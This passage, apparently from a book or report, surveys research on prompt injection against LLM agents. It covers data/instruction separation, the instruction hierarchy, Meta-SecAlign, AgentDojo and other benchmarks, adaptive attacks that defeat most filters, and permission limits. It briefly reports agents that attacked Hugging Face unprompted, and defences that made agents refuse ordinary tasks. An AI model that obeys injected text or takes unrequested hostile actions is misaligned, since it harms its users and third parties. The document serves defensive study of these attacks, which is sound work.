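These models are old now, and the plain scores somewhat understate their ability to tell data from instructions. Developers train chat models to answer the user, so a model that answers a question in the user's message is doing what it was trained to do. GPT-4's rise from 20.8 to 95.3 per cent suggests that many of its failures came from not being told which part was data. Zverev and colleagues caution that GPT-4 may have had an advantage because it helped to write the test.

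Further training gave more discouraging results. Every model that received it scored above 93 per cent, but average utility fell from 67.8 to 50.0 per cent. Afterwards, Llama 2 followed only about one probe in six, even when the probe was where its instructions belonged. The model had partly learned to ignore this kind of request wherever it appeared.

Larger and newer models were no better at separating data from instructions. GPT-4 had a lower plain score than GPT-3.5, and Llama 3 had a lower one than Llama 2. The researchers suggest this is because a weak model has trouble doing two tasks at once, while a strong one classifies the paragraph and also answers the question about crows.

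A high score on this test is limited evidence that a model would resist an attacker, because the probes are harmless questions that nobody has reworded to get past a defence. An attacker needs only one wording that works, and even with a score of 95.3 per cent, GPT-4 followed hundreds of probes despite instructions in its prompt to treat them as data.

### Marking data inside the network

Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) later changed the model itself. Their method, *ASIDE*, gives data tokens a mark that no one can forge by writing text. A model first turns each token into a vector. ASIDE leaves the vectors for instructions alone and rotates those for data by 90 degrees, splitting each vector into pairs of numbers and changing every pair (a, b) into (−b, a), so that (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3). The network therefore receives a different vector for the word "send" in a document than in an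 instruction.

The application selects which tokens to rotate based on their source, so every word of an email is rotated, whatever an attacker writes in it.

The team added the rotation to six open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and trained them on about 52,000 ordinary examples of instructions and answers, none of which contained attacks. For comparison, it gave the same training to unrotated models, using special markers around the data and a prompt that explained the markers. Separation scores were 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points higher with ASIDE, and the models remained about as useful.

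Attacks also succeeded less often. The average attack success rate fell from 14.7 to 4.9 per cent on one benchmark of injections hidden in text, and from 45.6 to 28.1 per cent on a harder one. But on a variant of the harder benchmark, Llama 2 7B did slightly worse with ASIDE than without it.

To check that the rotation was responsible, the researchers removed it from the injected text alone, and the model obeyed the injections almost twice as often. This is good evidence that marking the source inside the network helps. But after the first step, rotated and unrotated tokens still mix in the same layers, and the model has to learn what the difference means. ASIDE therefore makes the boundary easier for the model to detect but, unlike a parameterised query, does not enforce it.

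ASIDE also requires knowing in advance which text is data. This is easy for an email program that never follows instructions in emails. The experiments covered only single exchanges and left general-purpose assistants, where the roles of instruction and data can change during a conversation, for later work.

### Text that sounds like the user

Most models rely on labels in the text to show who is speaking. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, studied what happens to these labels inside the network. They took passages from the web, put each one under several labels (such as "user" or "tool", the label for outside content), and trained a simple classifier to identify the label from the model's internal state. The passages were the same under every label, so the classifier could learn only what the label changed.

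They then gave four open models real user messages labelled as tool output. The classifier gave an average probability of 76 to 88 per cent to "user" and never more than 20 per cent to "tool". If the labels had worked as intended, it should have identified the text as tool output. By this measure, the way the text was written had more influence than its label.

The same team tested whether style could change what models do. In one experiment, they sent models chat messages that combined a harmful request with a fabricated passage imitating the model's own reasoning. These attacks succeeded 61 per cent of the time on average. When the researchers reworded the passages to keep the argument but remove the imitation, the success rate fell to 10 per cent. The attacker was the user, so these were jailbreaks, not injections from web pages. But the experiment is strong evidence that style alone can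 give a text authority, because the argument stayed the same.

Researchers tested indirect injection in 1,000 attempts to make an agent send out a private file while it summarised a web page. The command was always the same, but the text around it varied. The success rate rose from 2 per cent for the attacks the classifier rated least like a user's message to 70 per cent for those it rated most like one. The surrounding text might have influenced the agent in other ways too, but the pattern held after the researchers accounted for the speaker to whom the text was attributed.

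Most of Ye and colleagues' models ignored ordinary injections at least 98 per cent of the time. They think the models had memorised what familiar attacks look like and had not learned to check the source. This would explain why a model can do very well on a standard benchmark and then fail against a new attack. But Ye and colleagues examined the internal states of only four models, and the largest models may differ.

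A model's choice between conflicting instructions can depend on cues that have even less to do with authority. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave 14 open models instructions that no reply could satisfy together, such as two different ways to capitalise the same name. They kept the wording fixed and varied where each instruction appeared. When two instructions shared a message, the models followed the first in 72 to 95 per cent of the replies that obeyed either one. When the instructions were in separate messages, the first one's share fell by at least 20 percentage points, and in most cases the models then favoured the later message.

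The label reserved for the operator's own policy did not reliably help. In tasks that involved choosing a tool or a file, every model followed the policy over a conflicting instruction less often under that label than when the same words came in a user's message that said it was the operator's policy. By the researchers' count, at most 2.9 per cent of the replies mentioned the conflict or hedged.

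Models do distinguish data from instructions, but they rely partly on cues that an attacker can imitate, such as style and position. These tests don't refute the claim that nothing inside a model *reliably* keeps the two apart. Developers can try to give the source more weight by training models to rank instructions by where they come from.

### Instructions the user wants followed

A model with a perfect separation score would never follow an instruction in its data. If a user asked it to book a table through a restaurant's website, and the website had an instruction to enter a code from a confirmation email, the model would treat that instruction as information and stop without booking the table.

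*RAISED* (2026) uses a similar example of a confirmation code and counts refusing all guidance from tool output as a failure in its own right. Beyond the inconvenience, the objection is that the text alone doesn't determine whether a model should follow an instruction, as with the sales manager who wanted her colleague's email obeyed.

Li and colleagues built this difficulty into their tests. Each of their 60 tasks, in shopping, software projects and daily life, requires the agent to follow at least one helpful instruction from a third party. They point out that a sentence may deserve trust when it appears in a shop's official interface but not when it appears in a customer review. Most earlier benchmarks contained few helpful third-party instructions, so a defence could score well by rejecting every third-party instruction.

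Some defences seem to prevent an agent from doing much of its ordinary work. With no attack under way, an agent using GPT-4o completed 53.3 per cent of its tasks. Adding a filter called PIGuard reduced that to 10 per cent, and adding one from the company ProtectAI reduced it to zero. A third filter, PromptGuard2, left the agent's normal performance intact but let 27.2 per cent of attacks through.

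The objection applies to agents that run errands, for which a perfect separation score is the wrong goal. An application that only summarises or translates documents should never follow instructions in them, so a perfect score is appropriate there.

The objection doesn't defeat the comparison with code either. Web browsers routinely run programs written by strangers, because users want the pages to work. Browser makers restrict what any page's program can access, rather than trying to decide which programs are really data. Useful instructions in outside text therefore rule out a fix like the parameterised query, but not limits enforced outside the model.

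### Judging an instruction by the user's task

If the text can't settle the matter, perhaps the task can. Jia, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *The Task Shield*, proposed to stop asking whether an instruction is harmful, or whether it is in the data, and to ask whether it serves what the user wants. In their definition, an instruction e from a tool or from the assistant itself is acceptable if there is at least one user instruction t for which

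ContributesTo(e, t) = true,

meaning that e helps to achieve t, given the conversation so far.

In one of their examples, a user asks how to prepare the carbonara on a restaurant menu, and the menu ends with an instruction for the assistant to give recipes and costs for every dish. The instruction is harmless and on topic, but following it would not help with the carbonara, so the assistant should ignore it. In another example, the user says "Complete my to-do list tasks", and the list includes paying the electricity bill and buying groceries. These instructions also come from outside the conversation, but the user wants the assistant to follow them.

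Task Shield applies the definition by using a second language model as a checker. The checker extracts every instruction from each new message and scores each one from 0 to 1 against each of the user's requests. If an instruction's scores add up to zero, the checker sends the assistant a warning and restates the user's goals. It also blocks any tool call that fails the test.

Jia and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. Task Shield cut the success rate of the most effective attack from 47.7 to 2.1 per cent and raised the share of tasks the agent completed under attack from 50.1 to 69.8 per cent. The filters did much worse in AgentDyn, although the two benchmarks are not directly comparable.

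The checker is a language model that reads untrusted text, so an attacker can try to fool it too. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and say that they used one benchmark and one family of models. They tested standard attacks that nobody had adapted to Task Shield.

An instruction can also partly serve the user's task and still do harm. If a user asks an agent to pay an invoice without naming an account, paying it serves the task, but the agent has to take the account number from the document. Chang and colleagues treat changes to recipients and amounts as a separate attack goal. Task Shield would catch a payment to the wrong person if the user had named the right one, but it has little to compare the payment with if the user left that detail to the document.

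The rules in *AgentWatcher* (2026), a monitor that also judges instructions by the user's task, are meant to fill this gap by treating any source the user named as trusted. If the task is to read an email from Alice, the monitor does not count instructions in Alice's email as an injection. This would avoid flagging many legitimate requests, but it gives Alice, or anyone who has broken into her account, more authority than a request to read her email implies.

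The definition is weakest when the user's request is vague. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found that attacks succeeded much more often when users named no action and deferred to whatever the content said, and noted that Task Shield implicitly relies on a specified goal. "Complete my to-do list tasks" is a request of this kind. If a stranger adds "send the house keys to this address" to a shared list, that item contributes to the request as directly as buying the groceries does. To reject it, the assistant would have to know who wrote each item and whether the user meant it to follow that person's instructions.

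## Training models to know whose instructions count

An assistant working through a shared to-do list cannot tell from an item's wording whether its user wants the task done, but it can learn to consider where the item came from. Refusal training had taught models to judge requests by their content, so it did not prevent them from following harmless-looking requests from strangers. In April 2024, OpenAI researchers used much the same methods to teach a model to consider the source of a request.

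In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argued that jailbreaks, leaked system prompts and injections all occur because models often give a developer's system prompt no more priority than text from users or third parties. They compared this to a computer that runs every program with the operating system's full privileges, no matter who wrote it.

### Ranking instructions by source

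Their remedy was to train the model to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks conflicting instructions by their source. The system prompt ranks highest, followed by the user's messages and then the model's own earlier output. Search results and other tool output rank lowest.

A lower-ranked instruction is "aligned" if it fits the goals and rules of higher-ranked instructions, and the model should then follow it. It is "misaligned" if it opposes those goals or is unrelated to them. For example, a car dealer's chatbot should switch to Spanish if a customer asks, but it should not give gardening advice. Ideally, the model ignores a misaligned instruction and continues its task, refusing only if it cannot continue.

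To teach the model to follow aligned instructions, the team had a language model write compound requests, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, and split them into parts. They placed the parts at different levels of the hierarchy and trained the model to answer as though the whole request had appeared in the system prompt. For misaligned instructions, they trained the model to answer as though it had never seen them.

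Wallace and colleagues held that in a task such as translation, a model should treat nothing in the text as an instruction. To generate training answers, they ran a model with an explicit warning to treat any instructions in the text as data. They used GPT-4 to check the answers and discarded those in which the injection had worked anyway. They then removed the warning and trained the model on the remaining answers, so that it would behave as though the warning were always there. Askell and colleagues had used this technique, called context distillation, in 2021 with a prompt meant to make a model helpful, honest and harmless.

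For indirect injection, the team started with existing examples of a model browsing the web. They used reinforcement learning to train a second model to insert instructions into the search results, rewarding it for confusing the browsing model. They then trained the browsing model to give the same answer it had given before the insertion. They treated every instruction found during browsing or tool use as misaligned.

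The team trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on these examples and compared it with a version given only the general training. The hierarchy made the model more resistant to every kind of attack they tried. The largest improvement, 63 per cent, was against attempts to extract the system prompt. They had deliberately left some attacks out of the training data, including jailbreaks and injections through tools other than the browser, and resistance to those improved by up to 34 per cent. Describing the hierarchy in a system prompt, with no extra training, worked much less well.

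The improvement on jailbreaks is a little surprising, since a jailbreak need not conflict with any earlier instruction. Wallace and colleagues took it as a sign that the model had learned the hierarchy in general. It could also mean that the model had become warier of anything that looked like an attack. There is some evidence for this, since the trained model more often refused innocent questions about its system prompt and harmless requests worded like jailbreaks. But both tests used deliberately difficult borderline cases, and the team expected little effect on ordinary use.

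Wallace and colleagues wrote that their models were probably still vulnerable to powerful attacks. They also said later work could improve their rule that models should never follow instructions found during browsing or tool use. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) refines the ranking into a five-level hierarchy, in which breaking a rule near the top counts more during training than breaking one near the bottom.

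### Training a model to prefer the right answer

OpenAI did not release its trained model or data, but researchers at Meta and the University of California, Berkeley, have published a full training recipe and the resulting models. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) first gives outside text its own message type, separate from the system prompt and the user's messages. The software that assembles the model's input keeps each piece of text within its type.

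The researchers build each training example from two ordinary tasks. In one example, the user asks for a recipe and the outside text names the dish, an omelette. The researchers insert a question from an unrelated task, about the origins of yoga, into the outside text. They then produce a good reply, which gives the recipe, and a bad reply, which answers the question about yoga.

The inserted question is harmless and only its position is wrong, so the model cannot learn to reject it by looking for dangerous content.

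The training method, direct preference optimisation, adjusts the model to reduce

L = −log σ( β log [π(y₊ | x) / π₀(y₊ | x)] − β log [π(y₋ | x) / π₀(y₋ | x)] ).

Here x is the whole input, y₊ is the good reply and y₋ is the bad one. The model in training gives a reply with probability π, and the original model gives it with probability π₀. The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a constant that scales the comparison. L falls as the ratio π/π₀ for the good reply rises relative to the same ratio for the bad one. Unlike RLHF, the method needs no separate reward model.

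An earlier version of the recipe, SecAlign, always put the inserted instruction at the end of the outside text. Models trained this way learned to ignore whichever instruction came last, which in an agent is often the user's own request. One such model, based on Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, completed only 6.2 per cent of the tasks in AgentDojo with no attack under way, compared with 59.8 per cent before this training.

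Meta-SecAlign puts about half of the insertions at the beginning. It also takes the good and bad replies from the model's own earlier answers, so that the model does not also learn another model's style. The trained model completed 84.5 per cent of the AgentDojo tasks, and its attack success rate was 1.9 per cent, down from 14.7 per cent before this training. The rise in completed tasks seems to be specific to Llama 3.3, which had often failed to call a tool or had called the same ones repeatedly. Chen and colleagues could not determine why the training fixed this.

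Zverev and colleagues had found that training models to separate instructions from data made them much less useful. Meta-SecAlign largely avoids that loss. Across eight tests of usefulness, the largest drop was 2.7 percentage points. Training also made the model better at rewording imperative sentences without obeying them, raising its success rate from 19.8 to 78.9 per cent.

Like ASIDE, the method assumes that the application can already distinguish trusted from untrusted text, so it suits a summariser better than an agent that carries out tasks.

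### What developers say their models should do

Developers have also written the ranking into the documents that define how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec gives quoted text, attached files and tool output no authority by default. A model should treat any instructions in them as information, unless someone with authority has told it to act on them. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, treats documents, search results and tool output similarly. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should take note of them but decide what to do based on what the people it works for want.

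These rules are more flexible than the rule OpenAI used in training in 2024. They let a user authorize the model to follow instructions in an email, as the sales manager did with her colleague's email. But when a request is vague, the model still has to judge how much authority the user has delegated, and to whom.

A written rule also does not show how a model will behave under attack. Ye and colleagues found that a text's style could outweigh its label in the open models they examined. Developers and outside researchers therefore test directly how well models resist attacks.

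### How AgentDojo measures resistance

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sets 97 user tasks across four simulated workplaces, such as paying a bill or counting the day's appointments. Each workplace also has injection tasks, which are the attacker's goals, like sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account. The attacker's text appears where an outsider could plausibly put it, for example in the body of an email.

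The benchmark pairs every user task with every injection task in the same suite. The banking suite, for example, has 16 user tasks and 9 injection tasks, which makes 144 cases. The first version had 629 cases in all, and there are now more than 900, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*.

Debenedetti and colleagues report three figures:

- Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes with no attack.
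- Utility under attack is the share of cases in which the agent completes the user's task and does nothing the attacker wanted.
- The attack success rate is the share of cases in which the agent achieves the attacker's goal.

All three are necessary. An agent that does nothing has an attack success rate of zero, and SecAlign's version of Llama 3.3 came close to that.

Ordinary code checks the outcome by comparing the simulated workplace before and after the agent acts, for example to see whether money has left the account. Many other benchmarks use a language model as the judge, but an injection that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

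In 2024, the best agents completed fewer than 66 per cent of the tasks when not under attack, and attacks on them succeeded in fewer than 25 per cent of cases. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weaker ones often failed to carry out the attacker's task even after accepting it. A low attack success rate can therefore reflect a model's limited ability rather than its resistance to attack.

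AgentDojo's tasks are also fairly short and predictable. According to Li and colleagues, only 6 of the 97 require the agent to change its plan based on what it finds. A defence can score well by holding the agent to its original plan, but this would hamper the agent on less predictable tasks.

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on longer jobs. Its 40 tasks include debugging software and deploying systems, and the agent can run any command in an isolated copy of a computer. The 56 attack scenarios range from stealing passwords to inserting a compromised package, and the attacker's text can appear in places such as file names, settings files and program output.

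Across 19 models, attacks succeeded 19.6 per cent of the time on average as judged by a language model from the record, and 15.4 per cent as measured by code that checked for traces of the attack. Averages for individual models ranged from 3.2 to 41.9 per cent. Scores on a test of general knowledge and reasoning were only weakly related to resistance to the attacks.

No model openly refused in more than 1 per cent of runs, even though many of the attacks contained requests that a model might well refuse from a user. When attacks failed, it was usually for another reason, such as the agent ignoring the text or failing to carry out the request.

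Nguyen and colleagues also tested defences on cases chosen because attacks on them often worked. Adding cautionary instructions to the prompt cut the attacks' success rate from 58.2 to 14.3 per cent, though it made some models less useful. Safety filters designed for chat left the rate at about 44 per cent. These rates apply to one simple agent program, and the same models might do better or worse in a commercial one.

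### Developers' own figures

Developers report their tests in system cards, documents that accompany a new model and describe its abilities and risks. The table gives results published in 2026. VentureBeat reported the results for Claude Opus 4.6, the agency Digital Applied (2026) those for Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* those for GPT-5.6.

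| Model | Test | Attempts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 2.09% |
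| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacks | 200 per scenario | 0.41% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Indirect injection | Rate per attempt | 3.77% |

Opus 4.6's results vary with the setting, which can matter more than the choice of model. A company that read only the coding result would badly misjudge how the model behaves when it operates a computer through a graphical interface.

The figures suggest that newer models are harder to attack. In the June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic states that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an injection benchmark from Gray Swan, an outside company. In another card, Anthropic reports, based partly on a new benchmark, that Claude Sonnet 5 resists injection better than Sonnet 4.6.

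Indirect attacks remain much harder to stop than direct ones, according to tests OpenAI published on 3 August. Direct attacks written by GPT-Red, a model OpenAI had trained to attack other models, succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.05 per cent of the time. Indirect attacks succeeded about 75 times as often. Their success rates against the Terra and Luna versions were lower, at 3.32 and 2.94 per cent.

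Chen and colleagues tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro from outside the company, using attacks that had not been adapted to it. The attacks succeeded 2.3 per cent of the time on AgentDojo, but on Zverev and colleagues' separation test the model answered 74.6 per cent of the questions inserted in the data. The figures for GPT-5 were 0.2 and 52.6 per cent. Both models seem to have learned to resist attacks that hijack their actions without learning to ignore outside instructions in general. Hijacked actions matter more to most users, though a stray instruction can also slant a summary.

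### Why averages mislead

An attacker can usually try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt has an independent probability p of 1 per cent of succeeding, the probability P of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. At the 3.77 per cent that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.6 Sol, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 18 attempts.

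The meaning of an attack success rate also depends on whether it counts attempts or scenarios. If Fable 5's 0.41 per cent were a share of attempts, an attacker making 200 independent attempts would have a 56 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If it were a share of scenarios, the attacker would have failed in nearly all of them after 200 attempts each.

The results for Opus 4.6 show that real attempts are not independent. A single attempt succeeded 17.8 per cent of the time, so an attacker making independent attempts would almost certainly succeed within 30. Yet in 21.4 per cent of cases, attacks had still failed after 200 attempts. The most likely explanation is that some situations are easy to exploit and others very hard, so more attempts help little in the hard ones. The average success rate describes neither group well, and users cannot easily tell which group a task belongs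 to.

An attacker who learns from failure does better than the formula suggests, because after each attempt they can keep what seemed to help and change the rest. Standard benchmark attacks do not adapt in this way, and by the time a developer tests a new defence, it may already have been trained on the same attacks or very similar ones.

### Attackers who adapt

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations published *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), which tested adaptive attacks on 12 defences, two of them aimed mainly at jailbreaks. Most of the 12 had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the 12.

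Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attacker: an algorithm with access to the model's internal calculations, a model trained by reinforcement learning, an automated search, and people. Each automated attacker proposed texts, scored the results and used the scores to produce better texts. For each defence, the researchers chose the method they thought most likely to work. They did not limit computing power to what a typical criminal might have, because they wanted to learn whether a defence could be broken at all.

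Two defences that add reminders or markings to the prompt had let through as few as 1 per cent of AgentDojo's standard attacks, but the search succeeded against both more than 95 per cent of the time. Three of four filters failed at least 90 per cent of the time, and the fourth, PIGuard, failed 71 per cent. Many of the successful attacks looked like ordinary office notes, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also have blocked much legitimate text.

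More than 500 people attacked some of the same defences in an online contest. On a selected set of cases, the automated search succeeded in 69 per cent, while the contestants together succeeded in all of them. One person might have done much worse, but a defence has to withstand every attacker.

Nasr and colleagues concluded that a test cannot prove a defence robust and can at best show that a serious attempt to break it failed. OpenAI similarly warns in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

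### A contest with half a million emails

Sahar Abdelnabi, who co-wrote the 2023 paper on indirect injection, helped lead a larger contest that came closer to a real attack. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated assistant that reads a user's email and can send messages. Each of the 839 participants played an outsider who could only email the user. To win, a participant had to write an email that reached the model, got past any filter and caused the assistant to send a particular message to a particular address. In the hardest version, that message had to include a confidential figure from another email.

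The main phase ran from December 2024 to February 2025. It combined four email scenarios, five defences and two models into 40 challenges. The organisers explained how the defences worked and told participants which steps each email had completed, but kept the assistant's replies hidden. They did not penalise failed attempts, and participants sent 370,724 emails.

Fewer than 1 per cent of those emails succeeded completely. Getting past the filters partly conflicted with persuading the model, because a message bland enough to pass as ordinary mail was less likely to make the assistant act. About 19 per cent of the emails that the defences detected got the model to call the sending tool, compared with only 4 per cent of those that escaped detection.

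Almost every email in the contest failed, but a much larger share of teams eventually succeeded. In the hardest scenario, with OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the assistant, 60 per cent of the teams that tried beat a filter that examined the text, 31.8 per cent beat a second language model that judged each email, and 16.6 per cent beat all the defences combined.

Success usually took many attempts, however. Averaged over the scenarios, teams that beat the text filter had sent about 89 emails before their first success, and those that beat the language-model judge had sent about 506. The numbers varied greatly from team to team.

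The organisers then strengthened the defences, blocked close copies of earlier attacks and ran a second phase in spring 2025. Participants sent another 90,916 emails, and none of them got past the full set of defences protecting GPT-4o-mini. This is encouraging, but the organisers changed several things at once, so nobody can tell which change helped most. The phase also lasted only five weeks and used only the two simpler scenarios.

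Abdelnabi and colleagues later tried emails from the contest on models that the participants had never attacked. Of these emails, 58 per cent succeeded against GPT-4o, 47 per cent against GPT-5 mini and 22.8 per cent against GPT-5 set to reason at length. GPT-5's failure rate on AgentDojo's standard attacks had been 0.2 per cent.

Meta-SecAlign has been through more of these tests than most models, and its results depend heavily on the attacker.

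| Attack on Meta-SecAlign (70 billion parameters) | Tested by | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo's standard attacks | Chen and colleagues | 1.9% |
| Contest emails written for other models | Abdelnabi and colleagues | 32% |
| Automated search using the model's internal calculations | Chen and colleagues | 47.1% |
| Automated search adapted to the defence, on AgentDojo | Nasr and colleagues | 96% |

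The tasks differ, so the middle rows are not strictly comparable with the others. The first and last rows both use AgentDojo, and the main difference between them is how hard the attacker tried. Training still had some effect against a determined attacker. The same search succeeded 47.1 per cent of the time against Meta-SecAlign and 98.1 per cent of the time against the untrained model. Chen and colleagues themselves write that prompt injection "is not solved".

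### Rare enough to manage, or no guarantee

Some people conclude from these results that training can make attacks rare enough to manage, much as companies manage spam with imperfect filters. The trend supports them. Abdelnabi and colleagues had a model write 500 new attacks based on the techniques in the contest, and 90 worked against GPT-5.4-mini but only 10 against the larger GPT-5.2, although nobody had tuned the attacks to either model. An attacker who needs hundreds of attempts may also give the defender time to notice, and outside a contest nobody tells the attacker which filter stopped the last email.

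Others point out that a defence which fails under adaptive attack offers no guarantee, however well it does on average. Attackers can often rehearse, since anyone can buy access to a commercial model, build a similar assistant and fail 500 times in private before emailing a real victim. The victim's risk then depends on how well the rehearsed attack transfers, and the contest emails transferred to new models fairly well. An attacker can also send one message to thousands of people, so a success rate of 1 per cent is enough. Nguyen and colleagues cite another 2026 contest, in which attackers succeeded against all 13 models they tried.

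Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) that more training against known attacks will not remove the problem. They draw on contextual integrity, a theory of privacy under which a flow of information is proper if it fits the norms of its setting. An attacker can always construct a setting in which a forbidden flow looks proper, for example by posing as a doctor to obtain a list of medicines. A defender who tightens the norms to exclude such cases will also block real doctors.

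This is a strong argument against expecting perfection from a model that has only text to judge by. But it doesn't address how hard the deception is to construct, and training has made that harder. An attack that takes an expert several days threatens most people much less than one that works on the first attempt, as many did against Bing Chat in 2023.

How reassuring a low attack success rate should be depends mainly on how much harm one success would do. If an injection slants the sales manager's summary of a newsletter, she may be misled for an afternoon, and a model that prevents this 99 times in 100 is a real improvement. But she cannot get the quarterly report back if an injection sends it to a stranger, so a low average success rate is a poor reason to let the assistant send it without asking her.

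## Securing the application when the model can be fooled

If the sales manager's assistant has to ask her before it sends the quarterly report to a new address, a stranger whose email fools the assistant still won't receive the report unless she approves. A developer who adds this rule assumes the model will sometimes follow an attacker's instructions, and limits what it can do when that happens. According to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026), research on protecting agents converged on this approach between 2024 and 2026. In the systems the paper discusses, fixed rules outside the model determine which of its proposed actions go ahead.

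### Least privilege for an email assistant

The principle of least privilege is that a program should have only the permissions its task requires. Tymshare's compiler violated this principle because it needed to write one statistics file but could overwrite anything in the same directory.

An email assistant with full access to a mailbox can search years of private mail, write to anyone and delete messages, though most user requests need only a small part of this access. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe how an outsider could use such an assistant to leak confidential plans, ask a coworker in the user's name to ignore a security alert, or move an urgent message to a folder the user never opens.

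| The user's request | Permissions it needs | What an injection could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise today's mail | Read today's messages | Make the summary false |
| Tell regular collaborators about a holiday | Read the addresses on recent mail; send one fixed message | Add someone to the list of recipients |
| Send the quarterly report to the accountant | Read one file; send it to one saved address | Change the covering note, if the report contains hostile text |

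With these limits, the stranger can't use the email to obtain the report during the morning summary, because the assistant has no permission to send anything then. The developer also has to block less obvious ways for data to leave. Greshake and colleagues showed that a chat window could leak data just by loading an image.

Logging the assistant in as the user achieves none of this. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may give an agent access to a system without establishing which actions the agent is authorised to take there.

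Isolating the agent from the rest of the computer is not enough either. As a baseline for testing narrower permissions, *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) ran an agent in a sealed compartment of seL4, an operating-system kernel, and let it call every function in AgentDojo's banking and messaging tasks. Attacks succeeded in 48 per cent of cases, compared with 52 per cent without the compartment. The compartment made little difference because the attacker needed only the functions the agent could already call.

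A developer who assumes the model has been misled can also test the application on that assumption. In one of its tests, *Bounded Agents* (2026) inserts the attacker's tool call directly, as though the injection had already worked. The outcome then depends mainly on the controls around the model, so a model that resists injection can't make weak controls look effective.

Least privilege helps less when the task itself needs broad permissions. Suppose a user tells the assistant to answer an email with whatever information the sender wants from her recent mail. The assistant must be able to read a stranger's text, search private messages and send a reply, and those permissions are all an attacker needs to steal information from her mail.

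### Whether safety can belong to a model

Arvind Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor made a more general case for looking beyond the model in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). They argue that whether an output does harm usually depends on context the model lacks.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is a phishing email, which might mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to open a link. Many honest emails do the same. The harmful part is the page behind the link, which the attacker doesn't have to show to the model writing the email. A model could therefore avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails. Disinformation works similarly, since someone can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context afterwards. They conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly where the harm would occur, such as in email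 scanners and lists of malicious web addresses.

The essay is about misuse, in which the user is the adversary. It says the argument also applies to prompt injection, "though less strongly", but doesn't explain why. One likely reason is that a malicious user can deliberately withhold context from the model, whereas the victim of an injection wants the model to know where each piece of text came from. The application can label each piece by source, and a well-trained model can use those labels. But the model still can't tell from an email whether someone has stolen the sender's account or whether an unfamiliar address belongs to the accountant, though the application can at least look up the address.

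Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, objected that it sometimes makes sense to intervene in the model and sometimes in the system around it, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. The objection is strongest for a model's dispositions, because the model keeps them in every application. A model that rarely obeys strangers is safer in a mailbox, a browser or a coding tool, even if the developers of those applications were careless. Dispositions also mattered in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without any outsider telling them to.

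A simple calculation shows how the two positions fit together. If an attacker makes n attempts, each misleads the model with probability p, and a misled model can cause a loss of at most H each time, then

expected loss ≤ n × p × H.

Better training lowers p in every application that uses the model, while tighter permissions lower H in one application. A developer can do both, and Narayanan and Kapoor say that aligning models is not useless, so the disagreement is smaller than the two titles suggest.

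An attacker can raise p by working harder, as the adaptive attacks on Meta-SecAlign showed, but cannot raise H by rewording the injected text as long as the permissions are enforced. Permissions are therefore the better protection where a single successful attack would be disastrous.

### Three properties that are dangerous together

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers developers a quick way to recognise applications in which H is large. It lists three properties:

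- A: the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change something or communicate externally.

Meta based its rule partly on Willison's "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and external communication, but broadened the third property to include actions such as deleting a file. The rule forbids an unsupervised agent from having all three properties in one session until researchers find a reliable way to detect and refuse injections.

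The developer of an email assistant can remove any one of the three. Without A, the assistant reads only mail from trusted senders. Without B, it runs in a test environment that contains nothing private. Without C, it can send messages only to trusted recipients or only after a person has checked the draft.

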